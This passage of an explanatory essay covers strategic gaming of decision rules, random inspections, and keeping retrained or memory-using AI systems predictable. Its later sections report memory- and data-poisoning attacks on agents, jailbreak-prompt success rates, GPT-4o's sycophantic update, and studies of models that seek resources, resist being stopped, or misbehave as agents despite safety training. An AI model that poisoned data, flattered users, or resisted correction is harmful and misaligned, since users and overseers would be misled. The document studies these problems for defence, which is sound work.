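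The agency can respond by lowering the threshold to 68. Someone with a 71 would now have to remove three points, so he doesn't bother, and the agency again sorts every claim correctly. But claimants with a 69 or a 70, whom the agency meant to pay, must now spend 30 or 60 euros to be paid without a check. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, call this spending by qualified people the "cost of strategy". They give an example with the same structure, in which a pass mark rises from 50 to 52.

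The lower threshold works only if the agency knows how much gaming costs. If a point cost 20 euros instead of 30, claimants would pay for up to four points, and those with a 71 or a 72 would get through again. So the agency has to predict claimants' behavior about as well as they predict its decisions. Hardt and colleagues tested how much error their method could tolerate, using data on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Even with a rough estimate of the spammers' costs and only a little gaming, their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier. However, they had to model the spammers' reactions, and real spammers may be more inventive.

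### Gaming and real improvement

A claimant who learns that missing documents raise the score may send the documents. The claim is then less likely to contain an error, so the agency benefits when the claimant knows the rule.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies when a rule can encourage real effort instead of gaming. In its main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. A student can raise both marks by studying, raise the test mark by cheating, or raise the homework mark by looking up the answers online.

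Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of either kind of cheating adds 3 points to one mark. If the test and the homework count equally, an hour of studying raises the final grade by 2 points and an hour of cheating raises it by 1.5, so the student studies. If the teacher changes only the published weights, so that the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating on the test adds 2.4 points, and the student cheats.

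Sometimes no weights will get the student to study. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, the student could instead divide the hour between the two kinds of cheating and gain 1.5 points on each. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when students can replace studying with other effort that gives better marks, no rule that rewards higher marks will lead them to study. In all other cases, some weighted sum of the marks will.

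Two later models suggest where gaming is most likely. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), applicants close to the threshold choose manipulation, which costs less but might fail, over improvement, which is certain to work. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) compares a one-off decision with a series of promotions and relegations. In a one-off decision, nobody improves if improvement costs more than gaming. In a series, the effective cost of improvement falls from c to (1 − βγ)c, where β and γ are numbers below 1 that reflect how much applicants care about later rounds and how well their improvements last. If both are 0.8, the cost falls to 36% of c, so a suitable rule might encourage improvement even if improving costs more than twice as much as gaming.

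### Does it help to keep the rule secret?

Operators often hide their rules to prevent gaming, particularly in credit scoring. Hardt and colleagues consider this defence fragile because the rule may leak, and outsiders can often work it out from the decisions. In Germany, campaigners collected people's credit records to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study applicants who try to game a rule they know only partly. They define the "price of opacity" as the operator's error rate when applicants act on their own estimate of the rule, minus the error rate when applicants know the rule exactly.

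Uncertainty about the threshold can be expensive even for someone whose estimates are good. Suppose the agency lowers its threshold to 68 without telling anyone, and a claimant with a score of 70 gathers from friends that 69 is low enough. She spends 30 euros to reach 69, and her claim still goes to a caseworker. Her estimate was off by only one point, but people who game a rule tend to stop just past the threshold, where small errors matter most.

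Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 records from Prosper, an American lending website, to test how hiding a decision rule affects its error rate. Simulated applicants each learned the rule from a sample of past decisions. When the samples were small, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. With samples of 4,096 decisions, it still raised the error rate by about 4 points.

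Hiding the rule hurt honest people. When applicants had seen few decisions, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the good borrowers it would have approved if they had known it. One simulated user would have got a loan with her true details, but she changed them because nearly all her contacts had been refused, and she was refused too. Applicants with few contacts generally fared worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan also object that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

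The 9 points come from simulations in which the operator hid a rule designed for applicants who knew it, so they do not measure the harm of secrecy in general. If the operator had known what applicants believed, it could have adjusted the rule to those beliefs. The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that hiding the rule helps.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers an operator who keeps revising a hidden rule while applicants respond to an average of earlier versions. In the worst case, hiding the rule can multiply the operator's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight applicants give each version relative to the next newer one. If γ is 0.9, the factor is about 10. However, an operator who started with the right rule and never changed it would lose nothing by hiding it, because the earlier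 versions would be the same as the current one.

These results are evidence against secrecy as a general policy, but they don't rule it out. Hardt and colleagues accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well.

### Random inspections

An agency can also publish its rule and hide only which claims it will inspect. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Suppose a claimant gains 10 from a lie that nobody discovers, ends up 90 worse off if an inspector catches him, and gains or loses nothing by being honest. If inspectors examine each claim with probability p and never miss a lie, the expected gain from lying is:

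10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p

At p = 10%, the expected gain from lying is zero, and at any higher rate it loses money on average. The agency can announce the rate, because the deterrent works best if claimants know it.

If the agency instead inspects every tenth claim and people know the order, the workload is the same. But 90% of claimants know that nobody will inspect them, and each can gain 10 without risk.

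A published threshold has the same weakness. If caseworkers review every claim that scores above 70 and no others, a claimant who can get his score down to 70 knows that no caseworker will review his claim.

### An opponent who knows the next guess

Randomness also helps a system that has to make a series of guesses against an opponent. Suppose a deterministic filter labels 1,000 cases as fraudulent or sound, one at a time, and learns the right answer after each. An opponent with a copy of the filter computes each guess in advance and arranges for the opposite to be true, so the filter is wrong all 1,000 times.

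Two very simple rules would do better, one that always guesses "fraudulent" and one that always guesses "sound". Exactly one of them is right in each round, so together they make 1,000 mistakes, and the better one makes at most 500. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls this Cover's impossibility result. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a more general version, in which an opponent can make a deterministic learner wrong in all T rounds while the best of K simple rules is wrong at most T/K times.

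A learner that chooses at random can avoid this. One standard method is Hedge, which Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, presents in his opening chapter. For this game, it would work as follows:

1. The learner gives each of the two simple rules a weight of 1.
2. In each round, it picks one of them at random, with probabilities in proportion to their weights, and makes that rule's guess.
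3. When it learns the right answer, it reduces the weight of the rule that was wrong by about 7%.

*Robust Online Learning* (2026) states the general result that, over T rounds, a randomised learner's expected number of mistakes can exceed that of the best of N rules by at most an amount proportional to √(T log N). For Hedge, the limit is √(T ln N / 2), which is about 19 mistakes with 1,000 rounds and two rules.

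This limit is most useful when one of the rules is good. If "sound" is wrong only 100 times, the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most about 119, compared with about 500 from tossing a coin. If the opponent makes both rules wrong 500 times, the learner may do no better than a coin, which would make it useless as a fraud filter even though it would still make far fewer than 1,000 mistakes.

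The guarantee also requires the opponent to choose before the random draw, when he may know the learner's probabilities but not the result. If he knows the seed of the random number generator, he can compute every draw in advance, and the learner is as vulnerable as a deterministic one. An agency that fixes a seed and publishes it so that others can repeat its results would make this possible, unless it waits until the round is over to publish.

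### Drawing lots at the threshold

An operator can also randomize the decision rule itself. In one of Braverman and Garg's examples, half the applicants are unqualified and have a feature value of 1, and the other half are qualified and have a value of 2. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and changing a 1 into a 2 costs 0.5. If the operator accepts only people with a 2, everyone with a 1 changes it and gets in, so half the decisions are wrong. Half are also wrong if the operator accepts everyone or no one.

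But suppose the operator accepts everyone with a 2 and half of those with a 1, chosen at random. Changing a 1 into a 2 would raise an applicant's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%, but that gain is exactly equal to the effort of making the change, so nobody does it. The operator then judges 75% of applicants correctly on average.

The lottery works better here because the operator can't set a threshold above 2, the highest possible value. The benefits agency can move its threshold, so the comparison there is less clear. A third of 90 euros is 30 euros, so gaming is no longer worthwhile if each extra point raises the chance of referral by no more than a third.

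| Score before gaming | Threshold of 70 | Threshold of 68 | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | Paid | Paid after spending 30 euros | Paid |
| 70 | Paid | Paid after spending 60 euros | 1 in 3 chance of referral |
| 71 | Paid after spending 30 euros | Referred | 2 in 3 chance of referral |
| 72 | Paid after spending 60 euros | Referred | Referred |

Under the lottery, nobody spends money on gaming, but some sound claims go to a caseworker and some doubtful ones don't. The threshold of 68 sorts every claim correctly, but it costs honest claimants money. The lottery has the same form as the fairness condition Dwork and colleagues proposed, except that it uses the cost of changing one's details instead of the distance between two people.

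Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, show that the best randomised rule is never less accurate than the best deterministic one, and is sometimes more accurate. It can't be less accurate because a deterministic rule is a randomised rule in which every probability is 0% or 100%.

Braverman and Garg point out two obstacles to using a lottery. The law may require the same outcome for people with identical details, and the operator has a reason to break its promise to use the lottery. If the lottery stops claimants from changing their details, the agency sees their true scores and could sort them perfectly by quietly returning to a threshold of 70. Claimants who expected this would start gaming the system again. Braverman and Garg prove that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, every lottery more accurate than the best deterministic rule gives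 the operator this incentive.

A lottery can also do badly if an adversary controls who applies. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) describes a case in which no applicant has a reason to change their details, but the adversary can still choose applicants so that the operator is wrong at least roughly a quarter of the time.

They find that the operator does better by drawing a complete rule at random after the adversary has picked the next applicant, then showing the applicant the rule before she responds. The operator's average number of mistakes per applicant then approaches that of the best fixed rule. This works because the adversary can't plan around the draw, while the applicant's response to a known rule is easy to predict. The applicant's interests also partly match the operator's, since both want her accepted if she is qualified.

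Some of their methods also accept everyone at a few randomly chosen moments. Nobody has a reason to game the system at those moments, so the operator learns what unaltered details look like. A benefits agency could hardly pay every claim, but it could get this information by promising at random moments to investigate a claim fully, whatever its score.

### Randomness in image classifiers

Designers have also tried to protect image classifiers by randomly changing the picture, or the network itself, before each classification. They hoped that attackers who couldn't predict the changes would not be able to work out which pixels to alter.

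Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine recent defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), some of which used randomness. To attack the randomised ones, they simulated the random changes many times and averaged the results to find an alteration that worked for most of the changes. They defeated six of the nine defences completely and a seventh partly, though not all seven used randomness.

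*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) reports that most defences that randomly alter a picture before the model reads it had too little randomness to stop even standard attacks that did not average over the randomness. It also describes a trade-off, in which training a model to read the altered pictures more reliably makes the alterations less effective at disrupting an attack. Randomised smoothing is different because its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the noise works.

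Inspections deter people from cheating because those unlucky enough to be caught suffer a loss. A forger whose altered payslip is rejected may lose nothing if he can submit it again. Randomness can then help him because a later attempt may succeed, just as it helps a customer who keeps asking an inconsistent airline agent for a refund. An agency that uses randomised software should therefore keep its first reading of a document and limit new attempts.

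### A public rule with surprise checks

The agency could combine a predictable rule with unpredictable checks. It would publish the criteria, the threshold and the inspection rate, and hide only which claims the inspectors will pick. Honest claimants could then plan, and would not have to pay for advice about a secret formula. Cryptographers similarly assume that an enemy knows their method, and protect only the key. A secret draw is also easier to protect than a secret rule, because the agency can make a new draw every day and nobody can predict it from past results.

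The agency should draw claims for inspection after claimants have submitted their forms, for the same reason that a customer checking for tampering should choose which outputs to recompute after the provider has delivered them. It also has to prevent its own officials from targeting particular people. The cryptographic commitments of Kroll and colleagues could help with this. Inspectors can examine high scores more often, but every claim needs some chance of inspection. Otherwise, people who learn how to get a low score will know that they won't be inspected.

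The inspection rate and the penalty together have to be high enough to offset the gain from lying. If the agency inspects only 1% of claims, a lie that gains 10 has to cost the claimant 990 when an inspector finds it. If inspectors miss half of all lies, the 10% rate in the earlier example has to rise to 20%. Inspectors also need evidence that the claimant didn't prepare, such as the employer's payroll records, because they may not detect a good forgery by looking at it again.

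Inspections can also harm honest people. If inspectors examined 10% of a million claims, they would check 100,000. If nearly all the claimants were honest and inspectors wrongly accused one in 50 of the honest people they checked, about 2,000 people would be falsely accused. Heavy penalties make a low inspection rate effective, but they also make each false accusation more harmful.

The agency also has to keep inspecting when it seems pointless. If the checks deter almost everyone, inspectors will find very little, and a manager looking for savings may cut the checks. Once claimants notice, they have a reason to lie again. Braverman and Garg found the same temptation in lotteries, and a minimum inspection rate set by law would be one way to resist it.

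No realistic rate of surprise checks will deter everyone. A forger who uses a stolen identity, for example, may never face the penalty. Surprise checks also do nothing about gaming that breaks no rule. If parents fill the attic with books because a school counts them, an inspector will find as many as the parents declared. The school would have to measure something that parents can't buy so cheaply.

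## Can a system that keeps learning stay predictable?

When the benefits agency's inspectors discover a new kind of forged payslip, the agency can add the forged claims to its model's training data, and the next version may catch similar ones. But that version will also score some unrelated claims differently, so caseworkers and auditors will be less able to predict its scores.

An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after release through further training, feedback or stored memory. The experts who advised the European Commission warned that such systems may behave unexpectedly. People who supply the feedback can also deliberately teach them to misbehave.

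### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | What changes | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous training on feedback | Software adjusts the model's weights while people are using it | Anyone who can give feedback |
| Periodic retraining | Developers produce a new version from newer data, perhaps every few months | Anyone whose data or findings enter the training set |
| Stored memory | The weights stay the same, but the system saves notes and reads them in later tasks | Anyone whose text the system might save |
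| Provider update | An outside company replaces the model behind a service, sometimes without changing its name | The company, and anyone who can influence its training data |

The agency retrains its scoring model periodically, so it can test each version before anyone relies on it. Continuous training leaves no time for that testing. If the agent that updates claimants' records has a memory, its behaviour can change while its model file and the file's hash stay the same. The agent could still be deterministic, since its memory is part of its state, but a caseworker who can't see the memory can't use that to predict what the agent will do.

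### Why not freeze the model?

A frozen model becomes less accurate as the world changes. Suppose the agency trained its model when a typical flat cost 900 euros a month, and the model learned to treat rents above 1,000 euros as a sign of error. If rents rise 5% a year, the typical rent passes 1,000 euros within three years, and honest tenants start to fill the caseworkers' queue. Fraudsters also have more time to study a model that never changes.

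But false findings can corrupt a model that keeps learning. Suppose 40 claims a year fit a certain fraudulent pattern, and the corrupt caseworker arranges to handle 30 of them. He records all 30 as sound, while his colleagues correctly record the other ten as fraudulent. A model that learns the pattern from these findings will put the risk at about 25%, when it is really 100%. Because the pattern is rare, he needs only 30 false findings, however many claims the agency processes. Souly and colleagues' results with 250 poisoned documents suggest that a small number of bad examples can also corrupt a language model, even when its training set is large.

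Claims with a score of 25 then go straight to payment, so no caseworker sees them and no honest finding can correct the model. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs determine the data it later learns from. It can also happen without fraud, if the model accidentally underestimates a risk and the agency stops checking for it.

Random inspections weaken the loop because inspectors also see some low-scoring claims. At an inspection rate of 10%, they would examine about four of the 40 fraudulent claims a year. Four honest findings wouldn't outweigh 30 false ones in the training data, but they could expose the caseworker if somebody compared them with his findings.

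### Tay

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the language of a 19-year-old American and was supposed to learn from its conversations. Some users sent it inflammatory messages, and it began to post racist and sexist tweets. Microsoft suspended it after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack by users who exploited a vulnerability.

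Tay is weaker evidence about learning than its reputation suggests. Many of the offensive tweets came from users telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft never said publicly whether it had built in that ability or Tay had picked it up. A frozen chatbot with a repeat command would have posted the same words. Other tweets were not repetitions. In one, Tay answered a question by denying the Holocaust. But outsiders can't tell how much of the content of these tweets came from what users had taught it that day.

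The Tay case is better evidence about testing. Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident. That record did not predict how Tay would behave with an audience that included people determined to make it misbehave.

### Corrupted memory

Many newer agents don't change their weights during use, but they save facts, preferences and records of past work. If the agency's agent saved a false statement from one claimant's letter as a general rule, the statement could affect other people's claims months later. If the agent saved nothing, an instruction hidden in a letter would matter only when the agent read that letter.

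Tests on ordinary tasks may not reveal this weakness. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly with clean memories. When researchers corrupted the memories and used no defences, 55% to 67% of responses shifted towards what the attacker wanted. These results come from a benchmark built for attacks, so they don't show how often real agents go wrong.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more readily were easier to corrupt. An agent that saves very little is safer but learns less about its work.

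People already try to exploit AI assistants' memory outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 attempts by 31 companies to make assistants remember them as trusted or preferred sources. These were real businesses seeking publicity rather than criminal hackers. Success varied between assistants and over time, and the count does not include how many people received biased advice.

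Filters can remove suspicious entries from an agent's memory, but they are hard to tune. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested filters on agents that work with health records. A filter that was too strict blocked every entry, and one that was too lenient missed subtle corruption.

The agency could also record where each memory came from and let caseworkers inspect and delete entries, as Microsoft recommends for users of its own assistant. It could run the same test claims twice, once with an empty memory and once with a copy of the live one. Differences between the results would show what the memory changes, although someone would still have to decide which changes were legitimate.

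### Better on average, different for individuals

Retraining can raise a model's accuracy and still change many decisions for the worse. Prediction churn, a term that Milani Fard and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the share of inputs on which two versions give different outputs:

churn = P(f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x))

Here f₁ is the old version, f₂ is the new one, and x is an input drawn at random.

Suppose a model answers yes or no, and an update raises its accuracy from 90% to 92%. If the new version corrects errors in 2% of cases and makes no new ones, churn (the share of answers that change) is 2%. At the other extreme, it could correct all of the old version's errors, 10% of cases, and make new ones in 8%. Churn would then be 18%, with the same gain in accuracy.

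| Errors corrected | New errors | Gain in accuracy | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 2 points | 2% |
| 6% | 4% | 2 points | 10% |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points | 18% |

New errors, where the old version was right and the new one is wrong, are also called negative flips. On a yes-or-no task, their share is half the difference between the churn and the gain in accuracy. If churn is 10% and accuracy rises by two percentage points, negative flips make up 4% of decisions, or 40,000 of a million claims. An agency that reported only the gain in accuracy would hide these errors from the people they affect.

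A new version of a model can differ from the last even if the data hasn't changed. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) points out that training starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, and that hardware adds variation. Two runs of the same procedure can therefore produce models that disagree about many cases. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) connect churn with the existence of models that are equally accurate overall but correct about different people. They use the disagreements among these models to estimate how many decisions an update might change.

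This variation is ordinary, but it helps hide manipulation. If retraining changes 5% of a million scores enough to alter the decision, an auditor who compares the two versions will find 50,000 changed decisions, including those on the corrupt caseworker's 40 claims. A better check would be to train the new version again without one caseworker's findings, see which claims are decided differently, and repeat this for each caseworker. The agency would have to run each comparison several times to separate each caseworker's influence from chance. It could afford to do this for a small scoring model but not for a large language model.

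### Reducing new errors

Developers have several ways to make a new version agree more closely with the old one, or to make the outcome of training depend less on chance.

An operator can train several models and average their predictions. This is called an ensemble, and it reduces the effect of random variation between training runs, but the operator has to run every model for every claim. Codistillation trains copies side by side and encourages each to match the others' predictions, so that the operator needs only one of them after training. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) reports that codistillation reduced the average difference between the predictions of two retrained models by 35% in a test on advertising data. That figure doesn't measure how many decisions changed.

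Developers can also use the old version as a second teacher, a method called distillation. In a simple form, the new model learns to predict:

target = (1 − α) × recorded result + α × old prediction

The developer chooses α between 0 and 1. Suppose the old model gave a claim an 80% risk of error, and a caseworker found no error, which counts as 0. If α is 0.5, the target is 40%, halfway between the two. A higher α reduces churn but makes the new model slower to learn from the old model's mistakes.

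This method weakens false feedback but may not defeat it. Suppose the old model scored the corrupt caseworker's pattern at 90, and the findings, most of them his, average 25. With α at 0.5, the new model would score these claims at about 58, still low enough for immediate payment. The method can also preserve an earlier manipulation. If the old model already scored the pattern at 25, the new one would score it at only about 63, even after the agency had corrected every false finding.

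*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) proposes keeping both the old and new versions of a model and choosing between their answers based on each version's confidence, measured at the end of training and averaged over its course. In the paper's own tests, this reduced churn more than ensembles or distillation did. The method relies on the models' confidence, which may be misplaced on a claim designed to deceive them.

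The agency can also identify in advance which decisions are likely to change when it retrains its model. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) recommends training one extra model on a resampled version of the data and checking where the two models disagree. On eight chemistry datasets, these disagreements predicted which answers would change after retraining better than a single model's own uncertainty did. The agency could send claims on which the models disagree to a caseworker. This is similar to Cooper and colleagues' proposal to abstain when models disagree, but it requires one extra model instead of a hundred. However, nobody was trying to manipulate the chemistry data, and a well-planted pattern might fool both models in the same way.

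### What changed in ChatGPT in 2023

Customers of a commercial service usually can't use any of these methods, because the provider decides when to change the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The table gives some of the GPT-4 results.

| Test | March | June |
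|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite numbers: correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Medical exam: correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Programming problems: code that worked as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion survey: questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions with a prompt meant to defeat the safeguards | 78% | 31% |

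The programming results show how a harmless change can break a customer's system. The June version wrote better code, but it added formatting marks around the code despite being told to give only the code. A person would have ignored the marks, but software that tried to run the whole answer would have failed.

On the medical exam, accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of the answers changed, so the June version had corrected some old errors while making new ones. Randomness accounts for some changes of this kind, but probably not most. On the opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, while two runs of the March version disagreed on only 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version on 7.0%.

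The first version of the study led to headlines about ChatGPT becoming stupider. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the results showed a change in behaviour (how the model responds to a particular prompt), not a loss of capability (what it can do). They noted that the code test had penalised the extra text without checking whether the code was correct.

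Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticized the numbers test, which at first contained only primes. They added 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. In their view, it was equally bad at the task both times and had only switched its default guess.

The figures in the table come from a revised version of the study, which includes 500 composites and reports code results with the extra text removed. They support part of the criticism. The June result is very close to the 50% a model would get on a balanced test by calling every number composite. But the March version got 84%, well above the 50% it would have got by calling every number prime. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any with a factor below 30, so that models couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last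 digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites in the range, most of which have a small factor, and the March version could recognise easy cases such as even numbers. It may have had a real but limited skill that the June version didn't use.

In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, one of the study's three researchers, said it was very difficult to call either model better or worse in general. The dispute matters less for predictability than it might seem because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a change in behaviour can break a product even if the model's capabilities are intact.

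None of these changes came from an attack. The update helped against the manipulation tested in the last row of the table, where the prompt meant to defeat GPT-4's safeguards worked much less often in June. A customer who kept the March version would also have kept its weaker defences.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

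OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to changes in how the model was trained. Training software scores the model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. For this update, OpenAI made several changes, including adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

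OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It began the release on 24 April and finished it the next day. By 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

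Users had not conspired to corrupt the model, and most presumably rated answers sincerely. The case still bears on manipulation because it shows that feedback can push a widely used model in a direction its developer doesn't want, despite testing. The trial with users was especially unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval, and the model's fault was seeking approval. A larger trial of the same kind could have made OpenAI even more confident in the wrong decision.

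### Measuring drift since then

Later research confirms that a model can change a great deal while keeping the same name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how chatbots respond in long conversations, including whether they agree too readily or push back. In August 2025, other testers had found that the version of GPT-5 offered to software developers showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, under the same model name, it showed about ten times as much helpful behaviour as harmful. Differences in method between the two groups of testers might explain part of the gap, but GPT-4o scored about the same in both rounds, which suggests that most of the difference came from GPT-5 itself.

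A comparison like this needs an estimate of how much results vary when the model has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) begins with a "null test", which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and its spread shows how large a shift must be to suggest a real change. Two of the paper's three question sets covered whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task needs, and whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these two sets had 30 questions in six wordings. The third set contained harmful requests.

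Kaplan then trained two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. His method could detect shifts of a few percentage points. The harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. These changes were concentrated in particular areas, so a single overall score would have missed them.

One of the models could write out its reasoning before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, and a difference became visible only at 90%. With reasoning off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An agency that tested a new version with reasoning on, then turned it off to save money, might therefore be running the system in a mode it had never tested.

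These experiments used two small models, and nobody was trying to evade the test. Kaplan also cites evidence that the type of task matters. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that further safety training made a misbehaving model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

### Managing changes

Software engineers have long used four practices to keep changes under control, and all of them apply to AI systems.

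1. They fix the version. The agency uses a named version of the model until it decides to change. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept its fixed versions available for only a few months, so a customer could postpone an update but not refuse it. An agency that holds the model file itself can keep it as long as it likes.
2. They run regression tests, which check whether a new version still does what the old one did correctly. For the agency, these would include the reference outputs it uses to detect tampering. It should count new errors separately for different groups of claimants, because a small total may fall mostly on one group.
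3. They release the new version in stages. The agency could first run it alongside the old one without using its scores, then let it decide 1% of claims, then more. A trial on 200 claims would miss a fault that affects one claim in 1,000 about 82% of the time, so the early stages mainly catch common faults.
4. They prepare a rollback, which means keeping the old version ready to restore. OpenAI could withdraw its update within days because the earlier GPT-4o still existed.

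Rolling back to an older model doesn't undo everything the newer one did. The agency would also have to remove the false findings from its training data, or the next round of training would bring the problem back. Any corrupted memories an agent had saved would survive the rollback, and wrongly refused claimants would still be waiting for their money. The agency must also keep the withdrawn version offline. Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing a week after its launch, and it soon began repeating one message several times a second.

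### Approving changes in advance

If regulators must approve every update, developers may leave known errors in place, but if updates need no approval, the system in use may soon bear little resemblance to the one regulators approved.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. The FDA first issued this guidance in final form on 4 December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024), and the current version dates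 from 18 August 2025 (National Law Review).

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, as long as each version still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a set of scans the company keeps for testing. Under the plan, the company could not sell a version that found 93%. It also could not sell a version that looked for tumours as well, however accurate, because the plan doesn't cover that use.

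The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to what it calls high-risk systems. The benefits agency's model would probably be one, because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits. Article 15 contains three duties that matter here:

- The system must perform consistently throughout its life in its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This concerns performance, not individual outputs, so a model with steady accuracy could arguably comply while many people's results changed.
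- If the system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The agency's failure to check low-scoring claims is a loop of this kind.
- The system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data. A corrupt caseworker is an authorised insider, so lawyers might argue about how far the general duty covers him.

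Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements. But a change to a system that keeps learning does not count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set them to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as benefits and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

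### Who chooses the tests?

Approving a range of changes to an adaptive system in advance makes it more predictable in one respect, because people can know which kinds of change it may undergo and which tests it will have passed. They still cannot know exactly what next year's model will do with a given claim. This predictability also depends on how well the tests keep changes within the approved range.

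Suppose the agency's plan permits any retrained version that judges at least 90% of 10,000 test claims correctly. The corrupt caseworker's pattern occurs in 40 of a million claims, so there is a 67% chance that a random test set contains none of them. One or two would hardly affect the result. And if the agency took the "correct" answers from its caseworkers' findings, the poisoned model would be marked correct for agreeing with the corrupt caseworker.

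Small changes can also add up. If each update may alter up to 2% of decisions, the system could differ from the original on as many as 20% after ten updates, without any update exceeding the limit. The agency should therefore compare each new version with the first approved version as well as the previous one.

Approval in advance moves the original dilemma to the choice of tests, because the tests also have to change over time. A set of claims from 2026 will be a poor test of how the system handles rents and forgeries in 2030. But if the agency renews the set from everyday feedback, anyone who can corrupt the feedback can also corrupt the tests.

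That move is still worthwhile, because a test set is much easier to protect than a stream of feedback. The agency could draw a few thousand claims at random each year, have two inspectors from another office check each one against payroll records, and keep the set away from everyone who supplies training data. The corrupt caseworker would then have to bribe inspectors he had never met, without knowing which claims they were checking. The agency could also plant known forgeries and false findings to check whether they change the next version.

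It also matters who approves the tests. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, the provider of a benefits system can carry out the conformity assessment itself, so the organisation that wants to release updates quickly may also decide how strictly to test them.
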